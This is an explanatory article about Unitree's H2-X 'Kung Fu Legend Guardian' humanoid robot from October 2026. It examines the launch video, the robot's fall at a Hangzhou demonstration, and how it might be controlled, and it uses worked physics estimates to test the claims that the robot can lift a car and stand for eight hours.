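# Unitree's H2-X "Kung Fu Legend Guardian" robot: the launch video, the fall at its live demonstration, and the idea of humanoid guards

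## The robot, the company and the events of 21 to 25 October 2026

The H2-X is a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. Unitree unveiled it on 21 October 2026 under the name "Kung Fu Legend Guardian", with a one-minute video of it fighting off attackers and rescuing people, and said it was meant for security work and emergency rescue. A day later, an H2-X fell during a live demonstration in Hangzhou and lost the lower part of a leg. Unitree had published few technical details, so press accounts of both events used figures for an older model, the standard H2 of 2025. Those figures may not apply to the H2-X.

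### Unitree

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016 and runs it as chief executive from Hangzhou, in eastern China. The company makes four-legged and humanoid robots and develops many of its own components, including motors, gear reducers, controllers and the laser sensors (LiDAR) that robots use to measure distances. In 2025 it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, the most of any maker, and took in nearly 1.7 billion yuan in revenue, according to *China Focus* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In the first half of 2026, its Chinese rival AgiBot shipped more humanoids than Unitree, according to counts by the research firms IDC and SAG cited in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026), an article on Unitree's third-quarter results.

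According to Unitree, its first full-size humanoid, the H1, stands about 1.8 metres tall and weighs only about 47 kg. The smaller G1 followed in May 2024 and became the company's highest-volume product. Wang said in October 2026 that Unitree had produced roughly 10,000 to 20,000 of them, which would make the G1 the best-selling humanoid in the world, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026). An upgraded version, the G1+, came out in September 2026 with changes to movement, perception and interaction, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026). Unitree released the H1's successor, the H2, on 20 October 2025, a year and a day before the H2-X.

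Unitree went public on 19 August 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It was the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. The company offered about 40.45 million shares, a tenth of its total after the sale, at 150.80 yuan each to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That price valued the company at around 61 billion yuan, or 9 billion US dollars, as Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) noted on the eve of the listing. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan. Unitree had been public for two months when it launched the H2-X, so the product video was also news for shareholders.

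Guarding and rescue would be new work for Unitree's robots. A week after the launch, Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reported that they mainly serve commercial shows and research and have not yet gone into production work on a large scale. The rest of the industry looks similar. IDC figures reproduced in Guancha's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026) show that research and education, performances and government data collection together took 69 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 percent in the whole of 2025. Other uses are therefore growing, but from a low base.

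Unitree spent 127 million yuan on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, about three and a half times as much as a year earlier, 胡 reported. The company attributed the rise mainly to AI models for robots, the computing power they need, a larger research team and new products. Revenue for the quarter grew by 70 percent, to 665 million yuan, while net profit fell by 17 percent.

### The H2 family and its specifications

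Besides the H2-X, the family includes the standard H2, an H2 EDU that buyers can program, and the H2 Plus, a research version with five-fingered hands and computing hardware from the US chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia announced in June 2026 that it would offer an H2 with Nvidia processors and AI models to researchers at institutions such as Stanford University, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026).

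For the standard H2, Unitree publishes the following figures.

| Property | Standard H2 |
|---|---|
| Height | 1.82 m |
| Weight with battery | about 70 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 31 (six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist, two in the head) |
| Maximum torque of a leg joint | 360 N·m |
| Maximum torque of an arm joint | 120 N·m |
| Arm payload | about 7 kg rated, about 15 kg at peak |
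| Battery | 0.972 kWh, about three hours of use |
| Main materials | aircraft-grade aluminium, titanium alloy, engineering plastics |

Unitree had not confirmed any of these figures for the H2-X when the press reports appeared. On launch day, ifeng's *宇树发布H2-X“功夫传奇”机器人，这次主打“守护* (2026) cautioned that the published numbers were for the H2 platform and that the H2-X's configuration would not be known until there was a formal specification. Five days later, Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* still noted that Unitree might have kept the H2's hardware or modified the actuators, joints, sensors or control systems. The family name suggests a similar body, so a height of about 1.8 metres is a fair guess. The torque is less certain, because stronger actuators would be an obvious change in a version that does flips and lifts cars. The only endurance figure Unitree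 gave for the H2-X, a maximum of about eight hours against three for the standard model, is for standing.

**Degrees of freedom** are the independent joint movements a robot can make. A hinged door has one, because it can only swing. A human shoulder has three, because the upper arm can move forwards and back, move out to the side, and rotate around its own length. Robot designers commonly divide a leg's six into three at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle. The standard H2 has 31 and comes without jointed hands. The H2 Plus has two hands with 22 each, which bring its total to 75. More degrees of freedom allow more varied postures but don't make any joint stronger or faster.

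Each of those movements needs an **actuator**, the unit of motor, gears and electronics that drives one joint. Electric motors small enough to fit inside a knee spin fast but turn with little force. The gears slow the rotation and multiply the force, and the electronics adjust the current many times a second so that the joint reaches the angle or force the control software has set.

**Joint torque** is the turning force at the joint, in newton-metres (N·m). It equals the force multiplied by its distance from the pivot, measured at a right angle to the force:

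torque = force × distance

A torque of 360 N·m produces a force of 360 newtons, about the weight of 37 kg, one metre from the joint. Half a metre from the joint, it produces 720 newtons, slightly more than the H2's entire weight of about 690 newtons.

The arms are much weaker. Forearm and upper arm together measure 0.69 metres, so if the shoulder is the joint that reaches 120 N·m, it can hold up at most 120 ÷ 0.69, or about 174 newtons, at the end of a straight, horizontal arm. That is the weight of roughly 18 kg, including part of the weight of the arm itself. Unitree's peak payload of about 15 kg fits this calculation.

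Both torque figures are maximums. Unitree labels the same 360 N·m a peak value on its page for the H2 Plus, and an electric motor can usually hold its peak torque only briefly before it overheats.

### Teleoperation, pre-programmed motion and autonomy

A robot that blocks a blow may be doing so in very different ways, which the terms below keep apart.

In **teleoperation**, a person controls the robot from a distance, moment by moment, as a child drives a toy car with a remote control. The car has no plan of its own and stops when the child lets go of the stick.

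A **pre-programmed motion** is a fixed sequence of movements that starts on command, like a washing machine's cycle. Software can still correct a robot's balance during a flip, but the flip itself stays as planned.

**Autonomy** means the robot itself perceives a situation and chooses what to do. A robot vacuum cleaner that detects a shoe and steers around it has a little autonomy. A robot guard would need enough to distinguish an attack from a hug.

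The categories can overlap in one performance. An operator might walk a robot into position by remote control, then press a button for a pre-programmed kick, and the audience would see one continuous action. The standard H2 comes with a manual controller, so having an operator nearby is a normal part of using it. Humanoids can also work without an operator under set conditions. Xinhua reported that many events at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 ran without remote control. According to Free Press Journal, it was still unclear on 26 October which method or mixture of methods Unitree had used in the H2-X video.

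### The sequence of events

- **Wednesday 21 October.** Unitree released the H2-X video and announced the maximum endurance of about eight hours.
- **Thursday 22 October.** An H2-X lost its balance on landing from a side flip, fell, and shed a lower leg. This happened in Hangzhou at the World Physical AI Conference, which doubled as a summit for Unitree's business partners. Physical AI, or embodied intelligence, is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. Wang spoke at the same conference about the difficulty of getting robots from demonstrations into practical use.
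- **Friday 23 October.** Unitree's shares rose 20 percent, the most that the exchange allows in a day, and closed at 624 yuan.
- **Saturday 24 October.** Guancha, a Chinese news site, reported the fall, by which time footage was spreading on social media.
- **Sunday 25 October.** More reports followed, among them TechWeb's *宇树H2-X人形机器人侧空翻表演时腿部脱落，官方暂未回应* (2026) in the morning and Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) in the evening. Global Times had contacted Unitree that day and received no reply.

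The robot fell on 22 October, and 25 October is only the date of some reports about the fall. Guancha dates the fall to 22 October, one day after the robot's release. Global Times, in an article published on 25 October, agrees, placing the launch on "Wednesday" and the fall on "Thursday". A summary attached to the TechWeb article could be misread as placing the launch on 23 October and the fall on 24 October, because it opens with the date of the news item, 24 October, and says Unitree had released the robot the day before.

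The 20 percent rise in the share price came after the robot's fall but before the press reports of 24 and 25 October.

### Price and availability

Unitree had announced neither a price nor a sales plan for the H2-X by 26 October, Free Press Journal reported. That day the company cautioned investors about risk after its shares had gained more than 65 percent in seven trading days, and on 28 October it published its third-quarter results. 胡, reporting on those results, mentions work on new products in general but not the H2-X. As of early December 2026, no full specification, price or sale date for the robot had been found.

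Unitree's online shop lists the standard H2 at 29,900 US dollars and marks it as out of stock. On its page *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot*, the reseller RobotShop asks American buyers for 40,500 dollars, including US tariffs but not shipping. It takes pre-orders, with deliveries in phases from the third quarter of 2026. Neither price is for the H2-X, and a version with a different battery or stronger joints could cost considerably more.

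## What the launch video shows and what it leaves out

Because no specification is available, the launch video is the main evidence of what the H2-X can do. It runs for 61 seconds, according to *Unitree H2-X* (2026), an article on Wiedza o Chinach, a Polish site about China. Unitree posted the video on X, YouTube and its Chinese video channel.

In some scenes the robot jumps, flips and hits cars, which only requires it to control its own body. In the others it acts out protecting or rescuing someone. A real guard would also have to understand what was happening, and a film can't show whether the robot did. The table lists the scenes reporters described, roughly in the order of the film.

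| Scene | What the robot does | Props and people |
|---|---|---|
| **Athletic moves** | | |
| Crossing a car | Rolls or jumps over it and lands | A car |
| Hitting cars | Dents a door with a kick, strikes a bonnet with its elbow, breaks glass | Cars, at least some of them in a scrapyard |
| Flips and kicks | Backflips, spinning kicks, several flying kicks in a row | None reported |
| Jump from about 4 metres | Lands, rolls and stands up | A platform or container; no mat reported |
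| **Acted scenes** | | |
| Intruder with a stick | Fights the intruder off | Presumably an actor |
| Attacker with a knife | Steps between the attacker and a seated woman and takes up a fighting stance | Two actors |
| Person under a car | Lifts the front of the car while someone pulls the victim out | A dummy as the victim, a helper, a car |
| Person in front of a car | Dives in, knocks the victim clear and ends up under the wheels | A child-sized dummy, a slow-moving car |

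### The athletic moves

Reporters agree on the kind of moves but sometimes differ on the details. 刘 and 朱 (2026), in *秀我中国｜会功夫的机器人来了 续航8小时*, a video report for Xinhua, call the first stunt a forward roll over a car. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 유니트리 H2-X 공개…'경호·차량 들어올리기' 시연, 최대 8시간 작동*, an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, describes the robot jumping over the car and landing. Landymore (2026), in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, calls it a front flip. A flip that clears the car is harder than a roll across its roof, because a rolling robot can support itself on the car, while a flipping one must get all its height from its own legs. The roll is the safer reading because it assumes less about what the robot can do.

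The robot's blows visibly damage the cars. They also show that it can hit hard and stay on its feet, which takes good balance because each blow pushes back on the robot. But the damage is not a measure of the force, since a person can also dent the thin sheet metal of a car door, and Unitree has not said what condition the cars were in.

The most useful account of the big jump is 东方财富网's *功夫传奇”，最长续航8小时！宇树科技，上新* (2026), a report reprinted from Shanghai Securities News. The robot leaps from a 4-metre-high platform, rolls to cushion the landing and then stands steadily. 김 describes a jump from a red container in a scrapyard at night, which is most likely the same stunt. A standard shipping container is about 2.6 metres high, so if the 4-metre figure is right, the robot jumped from something taller than a single container.

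### The acted scenes

Only Free Press Journal mentions an intruder with a stick. 中财网's *宇树科技发布人形机器人“H2-X”，站立续航约8小时* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, lists home security among the situations in the video. That would fit such a scene, but the item gives no details.

Most reports describe the knife attack. The fullest account is *Китайский Терминатор получил новую работу* (2026), from SecurityLab, a Russian computer security site. A man with a knife approaches a seated woman, and the robot steps between them, takes up a fighting stance and repels the attack. In Landymore's account, the robot scares the man off. Free Press Journal reports that it disarms him, which would be much harder because the robot would have to catch or strike a moving hand whose path it couldn't predict. The most reliable description is that the robot steps in and drives the man back. The people in the scene are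 acting, so the attacker could have slowed down, aimed wide or retreated on cue.

In the car rescue, the robot raises only the front of the car. A person then pulls out a dummy, as Life.ru's *Китайский робот-телохранитель научился драться и теперь готов умереть за хозяина* (2026) reports, citing the South China Morning Post. The lift lasts a few seconds, according to Internetua's *Здатний підняти автомобіль і витримати удар* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The force needed depends on the car and on where the robot grips it.

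Accounts of the last rescue differ on who is in danger. Free Press Journal says the robot pulls a pedestrian away from a car, SecurityLab says it pushes a dummy out of the way, and Global Times' Chinese-language article *中国最新款机器人，把外国人看呆了！但关注点却歪了* (2026) says it knocks down a child dummy. None of these reports mentions both a pedestrian and a child, so they probably all describe one scene with one dummy. Landymore adds that the car moves slowly and that the dummy goes flying onto the pavement, which could badly injure a real child.

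So the victims in both car scenes are dummies. The robot never has to pull, push or carry a living person.

### The notes on the screen

Unitree put at least four notes into the video, and first-hand press reports confirm each of them:

- At the start, a note in Chinese reads "全程实拍无加速", or "real footage throughout, no speeding up". 东方财富网 quotes it word for word.
- The endurance of about eight hours applies to standing. 中财网 took this from Unitree's Chinese video channel, and Free Press Journal found it in a caption on the screen.
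- At the end, Unitree advises people to stay two to three metres away from its robots and not to copy the extreme stunts, as SecurityLab reports.
- The car lift carries a note of its own, "道具实拍，仅供参考", which means roughly "filmed with props, for reference only". Global Times' Chinese-language article quotes it.

The note on the car lift, which most English-language readers will have missed, doesn't specify which objects are props. The dummy obviously is one, but the car might be too, and a car without an engine would be far lighter at the front. Global Times pointed out that Unitree had not disclosed whether the robot lifted the car unaided.

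The Chinese term 实拍 in the first note means that a camera recorded something real. It is often translated as "filmed live", which can mislead because the term does not mean a live broadcast or a single take.

If the note is true, it rules out both computer imagery, including AI-generated video, and faster playback, which makes a slow robot look agile. Suspecting computer imagery is reasonable with this family of robots. Live Science's *Watch new humanoid robot pirouette, pose and pull off deft karate moves* described the standard H2's movements as so fluid that viewers might mistake the real footage for AI-generated video. Viewers can partly check the playback speed themselves, but only if the film shows the whole drop in one shot. Any object takes about 0.9 seconds to fall 4 metres from rest, and at double speed the fall would appear to take half that.

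The note comes from Unitree, and no outside organization has verified the footage. But there is little reason to suspect animation, because an H2-X attempted a side flip in front of an audience the next day.

Even if the note is honest and Unitree altered no frames, the company may have filmed each stunt many times and kept the best attempt. With eight scenes in 61 seconds, the film must contain cuts, and a cut can hide a fall, a repair or a change of robot. The crew may also have marked in advance where the robot, the actors and the cars should stand, and an operator may have stood just outside the picture.

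### One scene, three kinds of control

In the knife scene, as SecurityLab describes it, a man approaches and the robot steps between him and a woman, raises its arms and drives him back. The film crew could have planned this outcome, so the footage can't settle who or what was controlling the robot.

With **teleoperation**, an operator watches the set from behind the camera. Unitree's teleoperation system includes a full-body motion-capture suit, according to *Hidden Details in Unitree's Latest WILD Humanoid Robot Demos*, a summary of a technology video. Sensors in such a suit measure how the wearer's limbs move. Software converts the measurements into targets for the robot's joints, while a balance controller keeps the robot upright. When the man approaches, the operator steps to the side and lifts both arms, and the robot does the same a moment later. The robot doesn't need to detect the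 man, because the operator recognises the knife and decides what to do.

With a **pre-programmed motion**, the robot starts from a mark on the floor and follows a set sequence. It might take two steps to the left, make a quarter turn, raise its arms and block once. The actor has rehearsed his walk to reach his own mark on time, and a crew member presses a button as he passes a certain point. The robot would make the same block if the actor were not there.

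To act autonomously, the robot would have to use its cameras and software to find the two people in the room, identify the object in the man's hand, predict where he is going and infer that he means harm. It would then have to decide to intervene, plan a path that doesn't knock the woman over, and adjust its arms as the man moves.

All three methods could produce the same few seconds of film. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the scene without warning. If the man came from the other side, a pre-programmed robot would block empty air. If he held a phone instead of a knife, an autonomous robot that works well would leave him alone, but so would a sensible operator. To rule out an operator, an observer would also have to see the whole set and check the robot's radio links.

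Unitree may also have used different methods in different scenes. For the flips, a pre-programmed motion is much more plausible than live copying of an operator, who would have had to do a backflip in the suit. For the acted scenes, either an operator or a rehearsed sequence would have been practical.

Unitree had not said which method it used. It said more about its G1 and H2 robots, which performed martial arts in February 2026 at the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* called this the first fully autonomous performance of its kind, and Supercar Blondie's *China just unleashed a fleet of kung fu robots* quotes Unitree itself using the phrase "fully autonomous". But a gala routine is choreographed, so the phrase probably meant that nobody was steering the robots by hand, not necessarily that they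 chose what to do. Even if Unitree had used the same phrase for the H2-X, it would not have answered the question about the knife scene.

Wang's forecasts make full autonomy the least likely of the three. He has said that embodied intelligence will have its "ChatGPT moment" when a robot can do about 80 percent of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from spoken or written instructions alone. 东方财富网 reports that he expected this to take two to three years at best, and possibly five to ten. The day after the launch, he said it could come next year, according to Global Times. On either forecast, robots could not yet do this in October 2026. The forecasts don't rule out a robot handling a single narrow, rehearsed scene without help.

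### What Unitree said and what the press made of it

Unitree's launch wording was fairly restrained. In a post on X quoted by Free Press Journal, the company called the robot a "Guardian", offered it as a machine to "serve and guard", and asked people to use it "safely and in a friendly manner". The same article, citing the Ukrainian outlet Hi-Tech, reports that Unitree also pointed to emergency uses such as lifting vehicles and putting out fires. Reporters described no scene involving a fire, and none quoted Unitree as claiming that the robot can recognise an attack.

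Chinese media varied in whether they addressed how the robot was controlled. On launch day, ifeng warned readers that the scenes did not prove the robot could carry out such rescues autonomously in real surroundings. Sing Tao Daily's *宇樹科技發表H2-X人型機械人 具備抬車與高續航能力* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper's American edition, cited unnamed industry experts who thought autonomous rescue needed further development. 东方财富网 called the rescues simulated, and Global Times, in English, wrote of a "simulated traffic accident", but neither mentioned how Unitree controlled the robot. Xinhua's short items focused on the athletic moves. Caijing's *宇树发布功夫传奇人形机器人* (2026), a two-sentence brief, said without qualification that the official video shows the robot can lift a car with its bare hands.

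In South Korea, 김 wrote that the footage alone could not show whether the moves were pre-programmed, teleoperated or autonomous, and advised readers to judge athletic performance separately from the ability to work alone. Landymore, writing for the American site Futurism, listed the same three possibilities and asked whether the robot could determine when to intervene without being told. VnExpress' *Robot hộ vệ có thể nâng bổng ôtô* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on the American site Interesting Engineering, noted that Unitree had not explained how the robot detects people, recognises danger, plans its movements or decides to act.

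Headlines often claimed more than the articles beneath them. VnExpress's full headline says that a bodyguard robot can lift cars and disarm attackers, but the article leaves open whether it can do anything without an operator. Life.ru's headline describes a robot bodyguard "ready to die" for its owner, though the article makes clear that Unitree staged all the rescues. Xinhua titled an English-language post *Meet "real-life robot superhero"* (2026). TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* put "8-hour battery life" in its headline but omitted that this figure applies only when the robot is standing.

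A month later, some of the qualifications had disappeared. On 23 November Internetua, relaying Supercar Blondie, reported that Unitree had built the H2-X as a personal bodyguard and that it works for up to eight hours without recharging. It also reported that the robot has 31 degrees of freedom, which is the figure for the standard H2.

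## Lifting a car and standing for eight hours

Simple arithmetic can test the claims about the H2-X's car lift and eight-hour battery. Unitree has not disclosed the car's weight or the robot's battery capacity, so any calculation must use the standard H2's figures for the robot and assume the rest.

### The force at the bumper

In the rescue scene, the robot raises only the front end of a car off a dummy. The car then acts as a lever that turns on its rear wheels, much as a wheelbarrow turns on its front one, and those wheels go on carrying a large share of the weight. To hold the front up, the robot needs:

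lifting force = weight of the car × (distance from rear axle to centre of mass ÷ distance from rear axle to hands)

A 1,400 kg car weighs about 13,730 newtons. If its centre of mass is 1.5 metres ahead of the rear axle and the robot grips the front bumper, 3.4 metres ahead of that axle, lifting the front takes a force of 13,730 × 1.5 ÷ 3.4, or about 6,100 newtons (6.1 kilonewtons, kN). That is the weight of about 620 kg, roughly nine times the weight of a 70 kg robot.

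Pulling a car is far easier than lifting one. VnExpress' *China’s 35-kg humanoid robot pulls 1.4-ton car* describes a video of Unitree's 35 kg G1 pulling a 1,400 kg car. One viewer objected that the car's mass was irrelevant because the force depends on the friction between the rolling wheels and the floor. The viewer had a point, since assuming a rolling resistance of 1.5 percent of the car's weight, the G1 needed only about 210 newtons, and lifting the front end takes nearly thirty times as much.

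The H2-X would need the full 6.1 kN only once the front tyres had left the ground. The weight of a parked car compresses its front springs, and as the bumper rises they extend and keep pushing the body upwards. If the front axle is 2.6 metres ahead of the rear one, and the two front springs together lose 500 newtons of push for every centimetre they extend, raising the bumper by 6.5 cm takes about 1.9 kN, less than a third of the full load, with the tyres still on the road. Free Press Journal describes the front end rising off a trapped dummy but doesn't say whether the tyres left the ground. If the underside of the car was holding the dummy down, a few centimetres might have been enough to free it.

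A stripped car would also change the result, and Unitree's note about props leaves open the possibility that the car was stripped. The engine matters most, because in many cars it sits near the front axle, far from the pivot. The table shows four cases, all based on assumed figures.

| Assumed case | Force at the bumper | Compared with the weight of a 70 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete 1,400 kg car, front tyres off the ground | 6.1 kN | 8.8 times |
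| Same car without engine and gearbox (250 kg, centred 2.7 m ahead of the rear axle) | 4.1 kN | 6 times |
| Stripped shell of 600 kg, centre of mass 1.2 m ahead of the rear axle | 2.1 kN | 3 times |
| Complete car, bumper raised 6.5 cm, front tyres still on the ground | 1.9 kN | 2.8 times |

Placing 200 kg of sandbags 0.8 metres behind the rear axle would help the robot further, reducing the force by almost 0.5 kN. There is no evidence that the crew did this, but viewers could not have seen it if they had.

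### What the knees can support

The robot has to hold itself up as well as the car. With the complete car, its legs carry about 6.7 kN in total, or 3.4 kN each.

Unitree gives 360 N·m as the maximum for a leg joint of the H2 but doesn't specify which joint. A comparison table in RobotShop's *Unitree H2 Overview* assigns the figure to the knee, which is also where Unitree puts it on the older H1. Whether 360 N·m is enough depends on how far the knee sticks out in front of the vertical line along which the load presses down. That distance is the lever arm:

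force = torque ÷ lever arm

For a force of 3.4 kN, the lever arm can be at most 10.7 cm. The H2's thigh and calf together measure 1.045 metres. If the two are equally long and the hip stays directly above the ankle (both assumptions), the knee can bend by about 23 degrees before the lever arm becomes too long. A deeper bend leaves much less force for the car:

| Knee bend | Lever arm | Load both legs can support, besides the robot itself |
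|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 9 cm | 7.2 kN |
| 60 degrees | 26 cm | 2.1 kN |
| 90 degrees | 37 cm | 1.3 kN |

When a robot's leg is nearly straight, its metal structure and bearings carry most of the load, so the motor needs to supply little torque. Similarly, a person can easily stand with a heavy rucksack, but holding a half-squat with it soon hurts.

So the knees could hold up the front of a complete car, but they could hardly lift it into position. Straightening them from a 23-degree bend raises the hips by only about 2 cm. Starting from 60 degrees raises the hips by a useful 14 cm, but the starting force is then only about 2.1 kN. That would be just about enough to lift the stripped shell. It would also be enough for the partial lift of a complete car, because the load starts near zero and grows only as the legs straighten and can push harder.

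### Back, balance, arms and grip

The waist is probably a tighter limit than the knees. Unitree publishes no separate waist torque for the H2, but it lists about 220 N·m for the H1-2, a variant of the older H1. The H2's body is 21.8 cm thick, so if the waist joint is in the middle and the robot stands upright against the bumper, the load pulls down at least 10.9 cm in front of the joint. A waist with 220 N·m could then hold about 2 kN, a third of the full 6.1 kN, which would need about 660 N·m. The H2-X may have a stronger waist, or it may have used a posture that brought the load closer, but on these figures a full lift of an unmodified car looks doubtful.

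Balance adds to the difficulty. A person carrying a heavy suitcase leans away from it, using their body as a counterweight. A 70 kg robot can't do much of this against a load nine times its own weight. Shifting its centre of mass back by 20 cm would offset the car's pull only if that pull acted no more than about 2.3 cm in front of the point where its feet support it, so its feet would have to be almost directly under the bumper.

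The arms have to pass the load on to the trunk. Unitree rates the H2's arm at 15 kg for a short time, so two such arms at their limit would hold only a twentieth of the 620 kg. They could hold more when hanging straight down, because an arm in that position works like a rope and needs little torque. But to hold 620 kg without exceeding the arm's 120 N·m of torque, each shoulder and elbow would have to stay within about 4 cm of the line of pull.

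The standard H2 has no jointed hands. That could be an advantage for lifting a car, since a rigid hook holds a load without a motor, while jointed fingers have to resist being pulled open. Many bumpers have a plastic cover that might tear off, so the hands would need to reach the metal behind it.

### Peak and sustained torque

All these limits use **peak torque**, which a joint can deliver only for a moment. **Sustained torque** is what it can deliver indefinitely without overheating. Sustained torque is lower because current heats the motor's windings. Torque rises roughly in proportion to the current, but heat rises with its square, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat.

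If an H2 knee can sustain a third of its peak torque, or 120 N·m, then at 360 N·m it would produce nine times as much heat as it can get rid of. The motor's metal can absorb that heat for a few seconds, and the lift in the video lasts only a few seconds. But a rescuer might need several minutes to free a trapped person, and the H2 has only local air cooling. To hold the complete car that long at 120 N·m, the robot would have to keep its knees within about 8 degrees of straight.

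Unitree publishes no sustained torque for the H2's legs. The arm payload gives an idea of the difference between sustained and peak loads, since the rated 7 kg is less than half the 15 kg peak. The company's four-legged B2 has a similar gap. It can carry more than 40 kg continuously and at most 120 kg while standing still, according to ICAR-CNR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council.

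The B2's joints also have a maximum torque of 360 N·m, yet its static limit of 120 kg is only about a fifth of the load of the complete car. A robot dog stands on bent legs, and manufacturers usually leave a safety margin, so the figure doesn't rule out a humanoid holding more. But it is another reason to suspect that the car in the video was lighter than it looked or rose only a little. Scales under its front tyres would have shown whether either was true.

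For athletic moves, peak torque matters more. In August 2026, when Unitree's "Superman" robot jumped two metres high, an industry insider told Yicai that the motors' explosive power was important to the feat and that the battery needed attention too. Absorbing the impact of landing is a different problem from exerting force.

### The energy behind eight hours

A lift takes very little energy. Raising a bumper by 10 cm against 6.1 kN requires about 610 joules, or 0.17 watt-hours (Wh), plus whatever the motors lose as heat. The standard H2's battery holds 15 ampere-hours, or 972 Wh, enough to supply 972 watts for one hour. What empties it is the power the robot draws hour after hour:

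average power = battery capacity ÷ running time

The standard H2's 972 watt-hour battery lasts three hours, so the robot draws an average of 324 watts (972 ÷ 3). If the H2-X has the same battery and stands for eight hours, it draws an average of about 122 watts (972 ÷ 8).

Unitree could have closed the gap with a larger battery. At a constant 324 watts, eight hours would take about 2,590 Wh, or 2.7 times the H2's capacity. At an assumed 200 Wh per kilogram, that battery would weigh about 13 kg instead of 5 kg. The extra 8 kg would make the robot more than a tenth heavier, and moving it would use more power. A battery that large would also depart from Unitree's recent practice. The H2's battery holds only an eighth more energy than the H1's 864 Wh, and the H2 Plus has the same 972 Wh capacity and three-hour runtime as the standard H2.

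Lower standing power is the easier explanation. A robot standing with its legs almost straight needs little torque at the knees and therefore little current. Bending the knees 5 degrees instead of 30 cuts the torque to about a sixth and the heat in the knee motors to about a thirty-fifth. Mechanical brakes could reduce the power further, because a locked joint needs no current. The remaining power would go mainly to the computers, sensors and electronics.

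The battery and motors may not have improved at all. Unitree's page doesn't specify what the H2 is doing during its three hours. If it is walking or performing, the same robot might last much longer when it only stands, and the increase from three hours to eight would partly reflect a different test. On launch day, ifeng noted that Unitree had not disclosed the test conditions for the H2-X. Eight hours of standing is therefore believable, but it doesn't show that the H2-X can work any longer than its predecessor.

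A guard would also need to run its cameras and AI software while standing. If we assume its AI computer draws 100 watts, a budget of 122 watts would leave only 22 for everything else.

### Endurance at work

Moving takes more energy than standing still. When the robot walks, its motors have to swing each leg forward, slow it down and support the body on one foot at a time. Lifting or holding a heavy load requires high torque, and therefore high current, even when nothing moves. In a fight, the robot repeatedly accelerates its limbs hard and then stops them, and much of the energy ends up as heat.

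How long the robot can work on one charge depends on how often it moves. If the H2-X has the H2's battery and draws 122 watts while standing and 500 watts while moving, a charge would last about 5.3 hours if it moved for ten minutes in every hour. If it moved half the time, a charge would last about 3.1 hours, close to the figure for the standard H2. Carrying a load also shortens the running time. According to ICAR-CNR, the B2 can walk for more than five hours without a load but only a little over four with 20 kg.

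RFID世界网's *宇树发布H2-X 功夫传奇* (2026), an article from a Chinese trade site, puts the endurance of most humanoids at two to four hours in practice. According to the article, manufacturers mostly measure their maximum figures with the robot still and lightly loaded, and endurance drops markedly when a robot jumps, fights or carries something. Free Press Journal reported that Unitree had not confirmed how long the H2-X lasts under load.

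*Robotics company unveils its new humanoid robot bodyguard and shares a video* (Renesis, 2026) called the eight-hour runtime a new record. But AgiBot also promises up to eight hours for its A3 Ultra, depending on the workload, according to eWeek's *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off*. AgiBot presented that robot in 2026 for factory, commercial and service work.

| Robot | Weight | Stated endurance | Condition |
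|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H2-X | not disclosed | about 8 hours at most | standing |
| Unitree H2 | about 70 kg | about 3 hours | not specified |
| AgiBot A3 Ultra | about 60 kg | up to 8 hours | depends on workload; two batteries |

AgiBot's figure is also a maximum, so the table doesn't show which robot would last longer on the same job. For the standard H2, Unitree gives three hours per charge, but Humanoid.Guide's catalogue entry *H2* lists two, which would mean an average power draw of 486 watts. Unitree's figure is the better one to use because Humanoid.Guide labels its entry "Not Verified".

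A robot can also cover a long shift by swapping batteries. The standard H2 has a quick-release battery, and three of them would provide about nine hours of operation, not counting the time spent swapping. Someone would have to swap them unless the robot learned to do it alone.

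## How a humanoid learns kicks and flips

A side flip requires both strong joints and software that sends every joint a new command dozens of times a second, each suited to what the body is doing at that moment. Unitree has not published how it trained the H2-X to do this.

The H2-X probably learned its kicks and flips through **motion tracking**, the usual method for such moves, judging by what Unitree has disclosed about its other robots. Engineers record a human movement and train a controller to reproduce it while keeping the robot balanced. In a speech transcribed in 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026), Wang Xingxing said that Unitree recorded dozens of classic kung fu moves for the February 2026 Spring Festival Gala and used them for AI training. He also co-wrote Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *OmniXtreme* (2026), a study of motion tracking whose first author is a different Wang.

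Unitree had shown similar moves on the standard H2 in January. *China's Unitree six-foot humanoid robot shows off precise flying kicks* (Ngo, 2026) describes backflips, kicks against a 60 kg sandbag and a spinning kick that shattered a hanging watermelon. But a controller fits one particular body, so Unitree probably had to retrain or at least adjust it for the H2-X. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in *王兴兴接受央视采访* (2026) that the new robot is 170 cm tall and weighs 65 kg, which would make it about 10 cm shorter and 5 kg lighter than the H2. If so, the earlier guess of 1.8 metres was too high, and with the same joint torque, the shorter legs could support slightly more weight than the car-lift calculations for the H2 suggest.

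### Recording a movement and fitting it to the robot

In a motion-capture studio, cameras or body-worn sensors record how a person's limbs move. LAFAN1, a widely used public collection, contains 40 such recordings, each several minutes long, including sprints, jumps and crawling. Ordinary video is cheaper and easier to find. *KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) started from 197 training videos of national-level martial artists, cut into 1,726 clips.

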